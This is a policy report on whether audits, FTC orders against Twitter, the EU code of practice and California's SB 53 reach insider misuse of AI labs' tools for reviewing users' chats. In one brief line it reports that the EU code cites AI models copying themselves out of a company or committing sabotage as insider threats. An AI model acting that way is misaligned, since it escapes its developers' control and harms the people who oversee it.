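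Many companies answer customers' questions about security with a SOC 2 report. The report gives an accounting firm's opinion on controls that the company has described, though people often call it a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A customer should ask for a Type 2 report and read the exceptions the accountants found. The customer should also check that the description includes the tool staff use to read chats, because a report with no exceptions may cover only the lab's developer platform.

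In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that such certifications add confidence in specific technical claims, but they see little evidence that outside checks of AI labs cover their organisational controls as a whole. They propose that labs set up an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks.

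Gomez and colleagues divide the team's work into audits of models, the systems around them, and governance. Access controls and logging belong to the system audits, which check whether the log captures what it should, whether alerts lead to action, and whether staff can contain an incident. These audits require less specialist knowledge of AI than model audits, because ordinary security auditors already know how to do most of the work. An audit of governance alone could miss problems in the systems themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit agency that had written policies for handling incidents but had not fixed known flaws, and that suffered a major breach in 2017.

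The paper favours an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. A purely internal team knows the systems but may not appear independent, while a purely external one would need the lab to send sensitive material outside. Auditors who helped design a control should wait before auditing it. High-risk areas are usually audited once a year, but a serious incident could justify checks every three or six months. A review tool that can open any user's chats seems high-risk. These proposals draw on practice in banking and other industries, and the paper does not test them at an AI lab.

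*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with deep access to non-public information. The auditors would examine the whole company, and the risks listed include the theft of user data, so the proposal covers review tools more clearly than proposals concerned only with models.

One auditing proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A lab could therefore probably still hide a back door into its chat database from auditors.

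Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. This suits review tools because an audit that counted 60 people with access is out of date once the lab hires an outsourcing firm with 200. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from its proposals, but the paper recommends strict rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

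| Form of assurance | What the checker sees | Who sees the result | Main weakness for review tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls the company has described | Customers, usually in confidence | The description may omit the tool |
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | The board | Outsiders may doubt its independence |
| Independent audit | Whatever the lab agrees to show | The public gets a summary; the board and sometimes regulators get the full report | The lab usually chooses and pays the auditor |
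| Confidential report to a regulator | What the lab writes | The regulator | The regulator may lack the staff to check it |

### Why some would keep insider defences out of public reports

Delaney and colleagues propose that labs describe their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from their reports on misbehaving models, to avoid helping malicious insiders. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in.

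The annex would present evidence on whether insiders have the means, the motive and the opportunity to do serious harm. For motive, a lab would describe its vetting and report how many people it had flagged. For opportunity, it would give the number of staff at each level of access, its test results and any breaches. The lab would also have to set out the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out. The lab would have 14 days to send a comprehensive update if a change seriously undermined its case that its internal use was safe.

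The proposal covers only harm that insiders do with a company's internal models. It covers a safety tester who misuses a model without its usual filters, but not a reviewer who sells users' chats. A lab could extend the proposal to its review tools with little extra work, since they would need much the same counts and tests.

Secrecy also protects a lab with weak defences. Delaney and colleagues concede that reporting helps only as far as the regulator can assess what it receives. A reasonable compromise would be for the lab to publish how many people can read chats, how often outsiders test the controls and how many cases of misuse it confirmed in the past year. Those figures would give little help to an insider.

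### The orders against Twitter

The US Federal Trade Commission has issued two orders against Twitter, and both reach support tools.

The first order against Twitter followed two break-ins between January and May 2009, in which intruders gained administrative control of the service. The FTC's *Twitter, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) explains that this control let them reset users' passwords, read private tweets and send tweets in users' names. The agency alleged, among other things, that Twitter had allowed easily guessed administrative passwords and had not limited administrative access to what each person's job required. Under the order, which became final in March 2011, Twitter had to protect against unauthorised administrative control, test its main safeguards and obtain an outside assessment every two years for ten years.

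The order was still in force in July 2020, when hackers again took control of users' accounts, this time through a tool that more than 1,000 people could use. Twitter should have had about five outside assessments by then. In February 2012 the FTC complained that an early assessment did not address three parts of what the order required, and the assessor, PwC (2012), replied with a fuller account. The assessments clearly did not keep access narrow, though it might have been even broader without them.

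The second order, from May 2022, arose from a different problem. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) accused Twitter of targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. More than 140 million users had provided this information. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty.

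The FTC's *Decision and Order* is more specific about staff access than the analysis of the first order. Twitter must control access to databases of personal information, systems that open users' accounts, and systems with information that helps people get into the internal network. The last category seems to cover the internal web pages that the hackers read in 2020 to find their way to the support tool. Twitter must also monitor for attempts to take over accounts, scan its networks for weaknesses every four months, and run a penetration test every year.

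The order is also stricter about assessors. An FTC official must approve them, they must identify the evidence they examined, and no finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by management. An AI lab could copy that last rule into its own contract with an auditor.

The order still has gaps. It specifies tests of networks but does not mention staged phone calls, although the 2020 attack began with phone calls. It also requires Twitter to reassess its risks and safeguards after an incident only if at least 250 users are affected. An employee who spied on 81 people, the minimum alleged in the Ring case, would not trigger that duty.

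In May 2026, X Corp., Twitter's successor, asked the FTC to cancel the order or end it by the end of the year. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) puts the cost of compliance at nearly $17 million, or roughly $4 million a year, and argues that everyone responsible for the original failures has left. It also reports that the latest outside assessment, by FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. This is the company's own summary of the assessment, and a clean result could equally mean that the order is working. The previous assessor, EY, had resigned in early 2023.

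The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on the petition in June. In a letter that Senator Markey's office published in July, senators urged the agency to reject the petition and noted that two Republican commissioners had called the 2022 order an "excellent settlement". The FTC does not seem to have announced a decision by early December.

Neither order binds AI labs in general. But the first case rested on a law against deceptive business practices that applies much more widely. The FTC mainly alleged that Twitter had falsely claimed to have reasonable safeguards. A lab that promises that only designated staff can read chats could face a similar case if the promise is untrue.

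### What the EU code and California's law reach

The security part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is mainly about models. Companies that sign it must "protect against insider threats", but the examples in the passage Delaney and colleagues quote are of models copying themselves out of the company or committing sabotage. The code also ties background checks to model access. Signatories must describe their security measures to the European AI Office and, as Gomez and colleagues explain, make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks and reporting the results to the board.

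The code could cover a review tool if someone could use it to cause a catastrophe, for example by turning off the safeguards against help with biological weapons. EU data protection law, not the code, covers a reviewer who reads a stranger's chats out of curiosity.

California's SB 53 has a similar focus, requiring large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own use of their models. The plan must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Selling one user's chats would fall far below these thresholds. Delaney and colleagues add that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, though a company must follow the plan it publishes.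 New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach review and support tools? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order of 2011 | Twitter | Yes, through administrative control of accounts | Assessment every two years for ten years |
| FTC order of 2022 | Twitter and its successors | Yes, explicitly | Assessment after one year, then every two years for 20 years |
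| EU code of practice | AI companies that sign it | Only where misuse could create a systemic risk | Reports to the European AI Office |
| SB 53 | Large AI developers | Only where misuse could contribute to a catastrophe | Regular reports to the state |

A lab could therefore comply with both sets of AI rules and still let hundreds of people read users' conversations.

### Insiders that labs do not claim to stop

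In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, its set of protections for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The company explains that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a state's intelligence service.

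This candour is useful, but the exclusion is narrow. The security part of ASL-3 is mainly meant to prevent the theft of model weights. A support agent who photographs a screen for $200 is not a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion does not excuse a failure to stop that agent. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, so customers should check whether the exclusion still applies.

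OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks from its models, states that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. Customers cannot tell from this goal which insiders could still defeat the safeguards. The lack of a similar admission is not evidence that OpenAI's defences are stronger.

Neither statement is specifically about staff who read chats or restore accounts. A business customer can ask a lab whether it has tested its review tool against a bribed reviewer or a dishonest administrator, when it last did so, and how long the tester went unnoticed.
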